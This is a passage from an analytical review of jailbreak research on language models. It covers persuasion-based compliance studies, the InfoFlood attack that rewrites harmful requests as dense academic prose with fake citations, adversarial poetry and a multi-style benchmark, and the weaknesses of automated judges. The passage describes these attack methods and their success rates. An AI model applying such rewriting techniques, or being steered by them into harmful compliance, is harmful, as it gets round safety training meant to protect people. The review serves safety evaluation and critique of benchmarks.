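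Their larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked for help making six regulated substances, which they chose so that the models neither always refused nor always complied. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length, tone and context. In the authority test, for example, the person asking was either a famous scientist or a stranger. The researchers ran every combination 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

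Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The authority prompts raised it from 25% to 35%. The largest rise, from 47% to 83%, came from commitment, in which the model had already agreed to a milder request. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19.

These are the best controls in any of the persuasion studies. Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, although none of them used the principle under test and all asked for the same six substances. The choice of scenario thus made a difference of up to 38 points, compared with an average of 16 for persuasion. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by their results, because the size of the effect depended heavily on how they had worded each principle.

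The figures also don't show how often the models would help with more dangerous requests, because the researchers left out substances that the models always refused to discuss.

### Authority, vocabulary or context

None of these experiments gives much evidence that vocabulary is the main cause. Ge's simplified summaries worked at least as well as the scholarly ones, but Ge's team simplified the argument for complying, not a request hidden in jargon. In SORRY-Bench, technical terms in the request itself raised compliance on every model. Vocabulary may therefore matter much more when it obscures what someone wants than when it only makes the justification sound learned.

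The case for authority is better, though "authority" covers several things. The Wharton study changed who was asking, while Yang and Ge changed which sources the prompt cited. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that these are at least partly separate inside a model. Adjusting the models' internal activity to help them resist wrong answers from cited sources reduced how often they accepted those answers by 3 to 17 percentage points. The same adjustment changed how often they accepted wrong answers from the user by at most 2.8 points.

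Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested whether the prestige of a cited publication affects how models answer factual questions, using seven models and 480 publications of varying prestige. Adding a citation increased errors on average, but a leading journal had no more effect than an obscure one. This is compatible with Ge's result on names and venues, because Ge's team removed them entirely and never replaced famous ones with obscure ones, so the presence of a source may matter more than its prestige.

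Even when a citation changes a model's answer, the model may not be deferring to the source. In an experiment by Khurana and colleagues, invented citations reduced accuracy most when attached to true statements, which models then wrongly rejected. The citations also made Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini less likely to accept false statements. Deference would have made them accept more of both, so these three seem to have become more sceptical, which ought to make a jailbreak harder. However, the experiment measured accuracy rather than refusal, and other models became more likely to accept false statements.

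Of the three explanations, context has the strongest evidence, mainly from Lin's swapped labels and the wide range of Wharton's control prompts. It is also the vaguest, since almost anything around a request counts as context.

A factorial experiment could separate them better. Researchers would write the same request in plain and scholarly language, each with and without a cited source, and give every version the same number of attempts. If $y_{vs}$ is the success rate, with $v=1$ for scholarly vocabulary and $s=1$ for a source, the extra effect of combining the two is

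$$(y_{11}-y_{01})-(y_{10}-y_{00}).$$

Suppose the plain request succeeds 5% of the time, scholarly vocabulary alone 15%, a source alone 25%, and both together 60%. The vocabulary then adds 10 percentage points without a source and 35 with one. Testing each feature only on its own would miss the extra 25 points that come from combining them.

Adding context as a third factor would double the number of versions to eight. The control for context should be a passage of the same length and subject that gives no reason to comply, since otherwise the extra length could explain the result. The researchers would isolate authority by keeping the cited work's title fixed and changing only whether it was a journal article or a blog post, which would avoid the problem with Yang's printed pair.

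It would also help to ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether each version of the request was harmful. This would show whether the attack persuaded the model to answer a request it labels harmful or fooled it into labelling the request harmless. The distinction is especially important for attacks such as InfoFlood, which put invented citations and dense academic prose into the same prompt.

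## InfoFlood and the test of dense academic prose, 2025

In June 2025, Advait Yadav and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Boise State University and Intel published *InfoFlood*, an automated attack that rewrites a harmful request as long, dense academic prose and tries again if the model refuses. They called the weakness it exploits "information overload". In one example from the University of Illinois's *Illinois information sciences researchers develop AI safety testing methods*, a 13-word request for a hacking plan grew to 194 words.

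The researchers tested four models with harmful requests from the public collections AdvBench, JailbreakHub and JailbreakBench. They compared InfoFlood with five earlier attacks, including the persuasion method of Zeng and colleagues. GPT-4 scored each reply, and only the maximum score of 10 counted as a success. On JailbreakBench, InfoFlood succeeded on 96% of requests to GPT-3.5, 96% to Llama 3.1, 86% to GPT-4o and 75% to Gemini 2.0.

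JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, so a figure like 86% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Gemini clearly resisted better than the two models at 96%, but its lead over GPT-4o is less certain.

### How much a score of 10 means

Counting only the top score is a good precaution, because lenient judges can inflate a success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and put them to three small open models. The attack succeeded 96% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when another model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. On one model, many of the apparent successes were only translations of the request back into English.

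A judge can still be inaccurate with a strict threshold. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that language models acting as judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. InfoFlood's scholarly prompts also invite scholarly replies, which a judge might score higher than their content deserves. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues added invented references to ordinary answers and had three small models rate the quality from 1 to 10. Qwen3-8B's average rating fell from 7.77 to between 5.46 and 6.30, and the other two models' ratings hardly changed. The experiment gave no sign that fake references raise scores, though GPT-4 may behave differently.

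The rewriting could also change what the request asks for. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found this problem in an older rewriting attack, ReNeLLM, which sometimes turned a request about stealing sensitive information into one about ordinary theft. A request that grows from 13 words to 194 could easily change in meaning. If the judge compares the reply with the long version, it could give full marks to a harmless literature survey that doesn't answer the original request.

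### Did the defences fail?

Yadav and colleagues conclude in their abstract that three common defences "fail to mitigate these attacks". That description fits OpenAI's moderation service, which lowered InfoFlood's success rate by 2 to 4 percentage points, and Perspective, which made no difference.

SmoothLLM, which takes a vote over misspelled copies of the prompt, cut the attack's success rate by about 30 points. On GPT-4o the rate fell from 86% to 56%, although the paper gives the drop as 40 points. An attack that works on 56% of requests is still a serious problem, so SmoothLLM failed as a sole defence. But it stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on GPT-4o, a much better result than Perspective's.

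SmoothLLM did better against InfoFlood than one might expect, since it had done little against Zeng's persuasive prompts and academic prose seems just as hard to disrupt by changing characters. Perhaps obscure words are easier to damage. Most readers can repair a typo in "yolk", but someone who only half knows the word "vitellus" may not recognise it if two of its letters change.

The judge's strictness is another possible explanation. Misspelled prompts tend to produce slightly worse answers, and a reply that drops from 10 to 8 counts as a successful defence even if it would still help a criminal. Comparing the average scores with and without SmoothLLM would help show whether the blocked attacks mostly ended in refusals or in slightly vaguer answers. If most of the answers were only vaguer, the defence worked much less well than a 30-point drop implies.

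The result also depends on whether the attack could adapt to the defence. Yadav and colleagues may have given SmoothLLM only prompts that had already worked on an undefended model, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* did with PAIR. If so, an attacker who kept rewriting prompts until the defended model answered would probably recover some of the 30 points.

### Comparison with older attacks

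According to the abstract, InfoFlood "consistently outperforms" the earlier attacks, with success rates up to three times as high. "Consistently" is slightly too strong, since one of the five earlier attacks did better on one of the three benchmarks. "Up to three times" describes the most favourable comparison, so readers can't infer the usual advantage from it.

Comparisons between attacks also depend on how many tries each one gets, which matters for a method that rewrites a prompt after a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues showed that this can change a ranking. On the open model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rephrased requests succeeded 64% of the time, against 32% for DeepInception, which wraps a request in science fiction. When the researchers gave each attack up to five responses per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and rephrasing fell to 16%. The change also cut the number of separate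 starting points for rephrasing from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

Like Chouldechova and colleagues, they put unaltered requests to Llama 2 repeatedly. After 100 tries each, half of the 50 requests had produced at least one harmful answer according to the stricter automated judge, and about 42% had according to one researcher's own reading. InfoFlood also uses retries, so its results would have to beat those of plain repetition.

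InfoFlood's targets were also fairly easy to jailbreak. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them on the same requests with the same judge. They did not include InfoFlood, but the ten models they tested included two of its targets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded an average of 78.8% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 74.5% on GPT-4o, and even the least effective one worked on half the requests to GPT-3.5. InfoFlood's 96% and 86% are above those averages, although the requests and judge were different. Still, jailbreaking GPT-3.5 was unremarkable by 2025. On the newer GPT-5.1, the average was 29.5%, with attacks ranging from 0% to 94%.

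Fang and colleagues also grouped the attacks by how they presented the request. Attacks that mainly reworded it had the lowest average success rate across the ten models, at 39.3%, compared with 60.1% for those that put it in a story, role or other context and 66.0% for those that used formal structures such as code. InfoFlood did unusually well if it is simply a rewording attack, but part of its success could come from the academic context it builds around the request.

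### More words did not always work better

InfoFlood worked best when the rewritten prompts were roughly 190 to 270 words long, although one might expect success to keep rising with length if extra text overloads a model.

The overload hypothesis could still allow for a peak, because too heavy a load would impair a model's answers as well as its ability to refuse, and if only perfect scores count as successes, any loss of quality would be a failure. In that case, very long prompts should fail because the answers are poor. If models instead *refuse* more of the very long prompts, overload is probably the wrong explanation. The peak alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but counting refusals and poor answers separately could.

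*JailNewsBench* (2026) tested five ways of getting models to write fake news, including "context overload", which gave them far too much background information. It succeeded fairly often, but the fake news was less harmful and less coherent. The paper suggests that the excess information confused the models. InfoFlood's successful replies, by contrast, earned the highest possible score, so those models can't have been very confused.

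The peak could also result from how InfoFlood revises prompts. It rewrites a prompt when the model refuses, so the requests that the model refuses most often may go through the most rewrites and end up with the longest prompts. Long prompts would then fail more often because they contain harder requests. To measure the effect of length itself, researchers would have to write short, medium and long versions of the same request and give each version the same number of tries.

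Evidence from harmless tasks also suggests that complexity has little effect on refusals. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' wrongful refusals to make hateful text less offensive. Across five model families, the refused texts were similar to the rest in length, number of clauses and grammatical complexity. However, the texts were ordinary writing, and complexity could affect wrongful and justified refusals differently.

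### Jargon, sources and purpose

In the university's article, Yadav wondered whether a model will answer a request buried in dense academic jargon "because it doesn't really understand what the question means". A model that didn't understand the question couldn't give an answer worth 10 points, so this can't be literally true, and the jargon could at most hide the harm in the request.

The same article credits the attack to "excessive linguistic complexity and fake sources", but the main results are for complete rewrites, so they can't show how much of the 86% on GPT-4o came from difficult prose, how much from invented citations and how much from making a crime sound like a research problem. Testing a plain-English version with the same citations and academic purpose would help separate these effects. If information overload explains the attack, that version should do much worse. In SORRY-Bench,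 which used different requests and a different judge, technical terms alone had a much smaller effect on GPT-4o, so citations, framing and repeated attempts could account for much of InfoFlood's success.

Rewriting a short command as an essay may change its grammar as well as its complexity. *Mood Matters* (2026) compared harmful requests phrased as commands, statements and other kinds of sentence. The model refused 100% of the commands and 98% of the statements. It also wrongly refused harmless prompts most often in these two forms, at 25% and 30%. An academic rewrite that turns a command into another kind of sentence might therefore get fewer refusals even if every word were simple.

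However, grammar probably doesn't explain most of InfoFlood's success. When the researchers suppressed the part of the model's internal activity that linked sentence form to refusal, the model gave harmful answers in only 8% of cases. They concluded that a request's harmful meaning could sustain a refusal even without cues from its grammar. InfoFlood would therefore also have to weaken the model's response to that meaning.

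### What the embeddings can show

Yadav and colleagues tried to show that it does by comparing the embeddings of three kinds of text: harmful requests, InfoFlood's rewrites of them, and safe requests. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text inside a model, and similar texts usually have similar lists. The embeddings of the rewrites were closer to those of the safe requests than to those of the harmful ones, which suggests that the model may have treated the rewrites as harmless.

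That is a natural reading, but embeddings also reflect length, vocabulary and style. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first for harmfulness and the second for formality:

| Text | Harmfulness | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1 | 0 |
| Academic rewrite | 1 | 3 |
| Safe request | 0 | 1 |

The rewrite is 3 units from the plain harmful request. Its distance from the safe request is

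$$\sqrt{(1-0)^2+(3-1)^2}=\sqrt{5}\approx2.2.$$

The rewrite is closer to the safe request, although the model represents it as exactly as harmful as before. For this to happen, the safe request only had to be a little more formal than the harmful one.

Real embeddings have thousands of numbers that nobody can label so neatly. Researchers could deal with this problem by matching the comparison texts in length and register. They could run harmless requests through the same rewriting process, so that a question about boiling eggs also became 200 words of dense scholarship with a bibliography. If the model's embeddings separated the harmful essays from the harmless ones as clearly as they separated the plain versions, the rewriting would not have hidden the harm. An overlap between the two kinds of essay would make the case for Yadav's explanation much stronger. Without such a match, finding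 that rewrites lie closer to safe requests doesn't settle whether that explanation is right.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the internal activity of several models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on the kinds of data they were trained on. The researchers then changed the meaning of the harmful requests but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the AdvBench requests fell from 99.5% to 20.6%, so the classifier labelled about four-fifths of these harmless sentences as harmful.

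When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless sentences, the classifiers' accuracy rose to 96%. They had apparently learned the wording of AdvBench requests rather than their meaning. A naive Bayes classifier, a method long used in spam filters, did nearly as well on familiar data by counting words and short phrases. InfoFlood removes the typical phrasing of a harmful request, and that alone might well move its rewrites away from the harmful group. However, Wang and colleagues rephrased only harmless text, and a classifier can miss information that the model itself uses.

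### Do real jailbreaks use complicated language?

A month after InfoFlood appeared, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) published *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, a study of 2.2 million real chatbot conversations from six public datasets. Two of the datasets came from contests at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where people tried to make chatbots misbehave. The researchers measured the complexity of a sample of 103,981 conversations in twelve ways, including length, readability, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was.

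They compared three groups of conversations: successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful ones and normal conversations. With so many messages, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so they relied on Cliff's delta, which measures how much two groups overlap. If $X$ is a value drawn at random from one group and $Y$ a value from the other,

$$\delta=P(X>Y)-P(X<Y).$$

A delta of 1 means that every value in the first group is higher than every value in the second, and 0 means that neither group tends to be higher. The mean over 36 comparisons was 0.016. In a single comparison with no ties, a delta of that size would mean that a randomly chosen value from the first group is higher than one from the second about 50.8% of the time.

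This average slightly understates the differences between the groups because positive and negative deltas cancel out. The standard deviation was 0.085, so a typical delta was closer to 0.09 in either direction. That is still below 0.15, the level at which the researchers stopped treating an effect as negligible.

Only three comparisons passed that level, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. Messages in successful jailbreaks tended to be longer (0.20), meaning that a random jailbreak message would be longer than a random normal one about 60% of the time. They also had less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and scored lower on a measure based on file compression (−0.16). These may not be three separate findings, since longer texts repeat more words, and the researchers found that length was negatively correlated with both of the other measures. The successful jailbreaks showed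 no sign of InfoFlood's elaborate vocabulary.

However, the study could easily have missed prompts like InfoFlood's, because the researchers sorted conversations by automated toxicity scores. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if the user's and the chatbot's messages both scored above 0.5, as an unsuccessful one if only the user's did, and as normal otherwise. Someone who swore at a chatbot about a late train and got a polite reply could therefore count as a failed jailbreaker, while someone who obtained dangerous instructions through a courteous academic exchange would probably be classed as normal. InfoFlood's prompts are unlikely to score as toxic, since Perspective didn't stop them.

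A small number of very complicated jailbreaks would also barely change Cliff's delta. If 2% of jailbreaks were denser than every normal message and the other 98% were typical, the delta would be only 0.02. Creo and colleagues partly addressed this by checking whether any measure followed a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are unusually common. None did, but a few very dense prompts could exist even without a power law.

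Creo and colleagues conclude that people jailbreaking chatbots are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity. In the dataset that best tracks change over time, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same, while the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023, probably because OpenAI updated its models. The researchers therefore think developers can stay ahead of ordinary users. They worry more about academics, who may be the only source of truly new and complicated attacks, and whose methods other people could copy.

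InfoFlood is a good example of what they had in mind. Few people would write 194 words of convincing academic prose to ask a 13-word question, but a program can do it for them. The two studies are compatible because one measured what users had been doing and the other what an automated attack could do. Together they suggest that toxic conversations rarely involved unusually complicated prose before InfoFlood, though it remains unknown whether polite ones did.

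### Reception and later tests

The attack became news in July 2025, when 404 Media published *Researchers Jailbreak AI by Flooding It With Bullshit Jargon*. The subheading, "LLMs don't read the danger in requests if you use enough big words", states the overload hypothesis as fact and leaves out the fake sources. The article's first sentence mentions them and says the trick could get a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb. Haohan Wang, the Illinois professor who worked on InfoFlood, thinks researchers spend too much time on requests like that. He told the university that people were more likely to ask about suicide or manipulating a partner, and that these requests deserved more study.

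OpenAI and Meta did not comment, according to ITC.ua's *AI's limitations fly away if you flog it with jargon and nonsense*. Google replied that the methods were not new and that ordinary users would not be able to use them. Disguising requests was indeed an old idea, and Creo's results lend some support to the point about ordinary users. But neither point explains why an automated version worked on three-quarters of the JailbreakBench requests to Google's model.

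The four models are now old, and the best way to find out whether InfoFlood still matters would be to run it on current ones. Two large comparisons from 2026 don't answer the question. Fang and colleagues left InfoFlood out of their 30 attacks, and Maple and colleagues keep their list of attacks secret to avoid helping attackers. Maple and colleagues tested eight open models with 264 harmful requests, both in plain form and rewritten using eleven known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose only from 11.08% to 18.65%, but that average includes weak attacks, and the models varied widely. The three smaller models gave unsafe responses about 21 percentage points more often under attack, while three of the five larger ones gave them less often.

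Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the improvement, including real robustness and errors by the judges. The models may also have learned to refuse any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, even a harmless one. A model that refused prompts written in dense academic prose would resist InfoFlood but be much less useful to academics.

Tests of related methods on newer models found far lower success rates than InfoFlood's. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) made 7,826 attempts on each of three models using the persuasion method that had been one of InfoFlood's baselines. The method succeeded 3.00% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Fixed forms of obfuscation, chosen without any feedback from the model, succeeded on only 0.17% of roughly 50,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. These are rates per attempt,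 whereas InfoFlood's are rates per request, so the decline is smaller than it looks. The newer models are also all Anthropic's, and InfoFlood was never tested on an Anthropic model. But persuasion succeeded much more often than fixed obfuscation on the two models tested with both, so a version of InfoFlood that still worked on them might depend more on its academic excuse than on its vocabulary.

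## Testing safety across writing styles, 2025 to 2026

InfoFlood used a single style, so its results couldn't show whether models had a particular weakness for academic prose or a general one for unfamiliar writing. In late 2025, researchers at Icaro Lab and Sapienza University of Rome began to test the second possibility by putting harmful requests into several literary and scholarly styles. They treat robustness to style as a property of a model that a test can measure. If $A_{\text{plain}}$ is the attack success rate for plain requests and $A_{\text{style}}$ is the rate for the same requests after rewriting, the gap is

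$$\Delta=A_{\text{style}}-A_{\text{plain}}.$$

Suppose two models each answer 2% of plain harmful requests. When the requests are rewritten, one model answers 4% and the other 60%. A test that used only plain requests would rate the two models as equally safe.

### Harmful requests in verse

The group began with poetry. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each of which set a scene and ended with an explicit request. In this style, the egg question might become:

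> A pale moon sinks beneath the rolling foam.
> Say when to lift it, set, and bring it home.

The 20 poems succeeded 62% of the time across 25 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all of them, while GPT-5 nano answered none. The poems are labelled the "Top 20" prompts in the results table, which may mean the researchers kept the ones that worked best. The table doesn't include plain versions of the same requests.

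A larger test avoids both problems. DeepSeek-R1 turned 1,200 harmful requests into verse, using five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. The requests came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Each model got one attempt at each plain request and one at its verse version. The average success rate rose from 8.1% to 43.1%, with large differences between developers:

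| Developer | Plain | Verse | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 62.2 |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 56.9 |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | 55.9 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 48.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 46.2 |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 38.2 |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 23.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 7.0 |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 3.1 |

How often a model answered plain requests was a poor guide to how often it answered requests in verse. Qwen's models answered about half as many plain requests as xAI's, but nearly twice as many requests written in verse.

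This is fairly good evidence that style matters, because the conversion to verse added no cover story or citations, and there were no retries. But the verse also introduced metaphor, unusual vocabulary and some narrative, and Bisconti and colleagues say they can't yet tell which of these weakened the refusals. They used only one model and one set of instructions to write the verse, so other poems might work better or worse.

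Three open models judged the replies by majority vote. All three were among the 25 models under test, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the poems. Human reviewers checked 600 replies and mostly agreed with the judges. The scoring rules counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so an attack could count as successful even if the reply contained little that would help a criminal.

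Bisconti and colleagues also noticed that smaller models often refused more. GPT-5 nano answered 1.5% of the converted requests, GPT-5 mini 3.7% and GPT-5 6.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered fewer requests in verse (0.6%) than in prose (2.3%), which contradicts the paper's statement that every architecture became more vulnerable. Small models may refuse more because they can't work out the request in a poem, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow Base64. But OpenAI's two open models showed the opposite pattern, with GPT-OSS 20B answering 23.3% of the converted requests and the larger GPT-OSS 120B answering 8.9%.

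Taranda (2026), in *Ar dzejoli var apiet MI drošības noteikumus. Ko tas mums īsti pasaka?*, reports that in follow-up work a model could tell verse from prose with high accuracy, so failure to notice the poetry is a less likely explanation for why poems get past safety rules. A model can evidently recognise a poem without recognising a dangerous request inside it.

### From poems to a benchmark

In January 2026, the same group published *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, which put harmful material into 40 science-fiction stories and asked 26 models to analyse the plots. The success rate was 71.3%, although in one caption that figure refers to the ten best-performing prompts. Anthropic's models answered 47.5% of the time. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones in the poetry study but did not here, so that pattern may be specific to verse.

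The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark followed in April 2026. Galisai and colleagues again started from AILuminate, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the requests in five styles:

- science-fiction stories
- bureaucratic and administrative language
- texts that scatter the meaning across fragments
- archaic theological prose, modelled on medieval scholasticism
- stream-of-consciousness memoir

The benchmark has 7,047 items, and Galisai and colleagues report results for 31 models. Plain requests succeeded 3.84% of the time. Success rates for the rewritten requests ranged from 36.8% for memoirs to 64.7% for scholastic prose, with bureaucratic language in between. These attacks did not require adjusting prompts for particular models or trying again after a refusal.

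Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, answering 9.2% of the rewritten requests, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did worst, at 81.0%. Anthropic's models averaged 16.7%, OpenAI's and Qwen's about 42%, and those of several other developers more than 65%.

The results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 are the strongest argument for testing style separately. It answered 74.1% of the rewritten requests, 72.5 points more than for the plain ones, which implies a plain rate of about 1.6%. The same subtraction gives Anthropic's models a plain rate of nearly 3%. A buyer who saw only the plain results would have little reason to prefer Claude to Kimi, and might choose Kimi.

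Models differed just as widely on the most dangerous subjects. Averaged across models, the success rate for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was 57.5%, slightly higher than for the benchmark's other two risk categories. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 answered none of these requests, while DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 90.7%. Judging from the percentages, each model probably received only about 45 weapons requests, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

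The paper gives the overall rate for rewritten requests as 55.75% in one place and 55.14% in another, and the gap as 51.9 or 51.3 points. The higher rate equals the simple average of the 31 models' scores, so the lower one may come from pooling all the replies. The list of models also includes GPT-5.4 nano, which has no results, and omits MiniMax M2.7, which has results. These errors are too small to affect the main finding, but they make it harder to know what each figure covers.

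### Style or task?

Each of the five styles came with its own analytical task, such as translating the bureaucratic text or settling the theological dispute, so the 28-point difference between scholastic prose and memoir may have little to do with style. The memoirs came with the task of psychoanalysing the narrator, which may lead to practical instructions less often than the other tasks do.

Comparing five models that appear in both the poetry study and the benchmark gives a rough idea of how much the tasks might add. The first three columns of figures come from the poetry study.

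| Model | Plain | Converted to verse | Hand-written poems | Benchmark's five styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 10% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.8% | 8.9% | 50% | 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9% | 23.3% | 65% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 70% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 49.6% | 70% | 61.5% |

Verse alone did not change how often Haiku refused, but Haiku answered a quarter of the requests when they used the benchmark's styles and tasks. GPT-OSS 120B's answer rate also rose from 9% to 56%. The tasks are an obvious possible cause, but the two studies used different judges, and theology may be harder for safety training to cover than poetry. The quality of the writing may matter too. Hand-written poems with no analytical task got far more answers from GPT-OSS 120B than the converted poems did, although the requests were different.

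*Say It Differently* (2025) comes closer to testing style alone. GPT-4.1 rephrased harmful questions in eleven tones, including polite, fearful and angry, without changing their meaning or adding other tasks.

The benchmark also contains only harmful requests, so a low attack success rate can't show whether a model refused because of the harmful content or because of the writing style.

### When a success isn't harmful

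The benchmark's judges probably made the gap look larger than it is. Three models voted on each reply, under instructions that included "When uncertain, classify as UNSAFE," which counts doubtful cases as successful jailbreaks. The judges also saw only the reply, so they couldn't check whether it answered the original request. To count as safe, a reply had to refuse, at least implicitly. An essay about divine will that neither refused nor helped anyone would fit neither label, and the judges would presumably mark it unsafe.

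The same rule applied to plain requests, but it would have mattered less there. Models usually refuse blunt harmful requests outright, and those refusals are much easier to label than a long theological analysis.

The best-known attempt at a stricter score is StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, with a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4, and found that the full replies were mostly empty or incoherent. Their scoring method asks a model whether the reply refused, and how specific and convincing it was, each on a scale of 1 to 5. After converting those two ratings to a scale of 0 to 1, the score is

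$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so any refusal scores 0. If a reply is rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing, those ratings convert to 0.25 and 0.75, and the reply scores their average, 0.5. A judge that checks only for refusals would count the same reply as a complete success.

Souly and colleagues compared nine automated scoring methods with the median rating of five people on 1,361 replies. On average, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, and one common way of using GPT-4 as a judge overstated it by 0.21. OpenAI's moderation service understated it by 0.16, and StrongREJECT was off by 0.01.

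Most of the 37 jailbreaks tested did much worse under the better scoring method than the original papers had suggested. PAIR and persuasion were among the few that worked well. This shouldn't reassure developers much, because an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would average a score of at least 0.95 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B.

A more recent study shows how badly a lenient judge can distort a comparison between models. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, had five small models generate 225 attacks each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, covering three harmful tasks. Claude judged GPT-4o's replies, and GPT-4o judged Claude's. One of the researchers then read every reply that the judges had called a success and counted those that gave concrete, usable steps. The results were:

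| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical success (model as judge) | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Effective harm (checked by a person) | 45.8% | 0% |

Claude was about two-thirds as vulnerable as GPT-4o by the first measure. But none of the 90 Claude replies counted as successful jailbreaks contained anything actionable. GPT-4o had often counted Claude's replies as jailbreaks because they were neatly structured, even when the content was a refusal. A rule against buying any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have excluded both models.

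The zero is less reliable than it looks because only one person read the replies, read each one once and kept no record of the individual decisions. Riegler and colleagues therefore regraded everything with StrongREJECT, counting scores of at least 0.5 as harmful. Two graders rated 42.7% and 44.0% of GPT-4o's replies as harmful, compared with 11.6% and 4.9% of Claude's. A third, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave rates of 13.6% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for Claude, but declined to grade 51 replies, 41 of them from GPT-4o. Even if all 41 were harmful, GPT-4o's rate would rise only to about 29%, so this grader must also have been stricter about what counted as harmful. All three graders still found a much higher rate of harmful replies from GPT-4o than from Claude.

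Riegler's study used different attacks from the benchmark, and only a quarter of GPT-4o's technical successes were false positives, so the study doesn't show that the benchmark's 55% is mostly false positives. For the other model, all of them were, so other studies' results can't be corrected by a standard percentage.

### The jailbreak tax

A reply can be specific and convincing and still be wrong. Few researchers are qualified to check instructions for a weapon, and publishing the correct ones would be a bad idea, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known, harmless answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. If $U_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $U_J$ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers, then

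$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{U_0-U_J}{U_0}.$$

Llama 3.1 70B originally got 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems right. When PAIR got it to answer them despite instructions not to, the tax, or share of the original accuracy lost, was as high as 91%, which implies an accuracy of about 8%. A judge that checked only for refusals would have counted the attack as a success.

Some attacks, such as filling the prompt with examples of a model complying, barely reduce the accuracy of the model's answers. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy, so a high success rate is a poor guide to whether the answers are any good.

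They also tested a model's existing safety training by rewriting mathematics problems to be about bombs, drugs and other alarming subjects. To check that the odd wording didn't itself make the problems too hard, they wrote matching versions about harmless subjects such as unicorns and magic potions, and used only the problems the model could solve in that form. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the alarming problems, but its accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

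This method would suit a benchmark of styles well. Researchers could rewrite the same mathematics problems as scholastic disputes and official memos and count how many a model still solved. If accuracy collapsed, many of the 64.7% of scholastic prompts that succeeded would be of little use to an attacker; otherwise, the benchmark's high success rates would be more worrying.

Jailbreaks seem less likely to make performance collapse in newer models. Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when jailbroken, was about as high for a large Llama model as for a small one. Zhu and colleagues later found that the tax shrank as Claude models became more capable, and the strongest attack they tried lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. Developers therefore can't rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse.

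### Newer models
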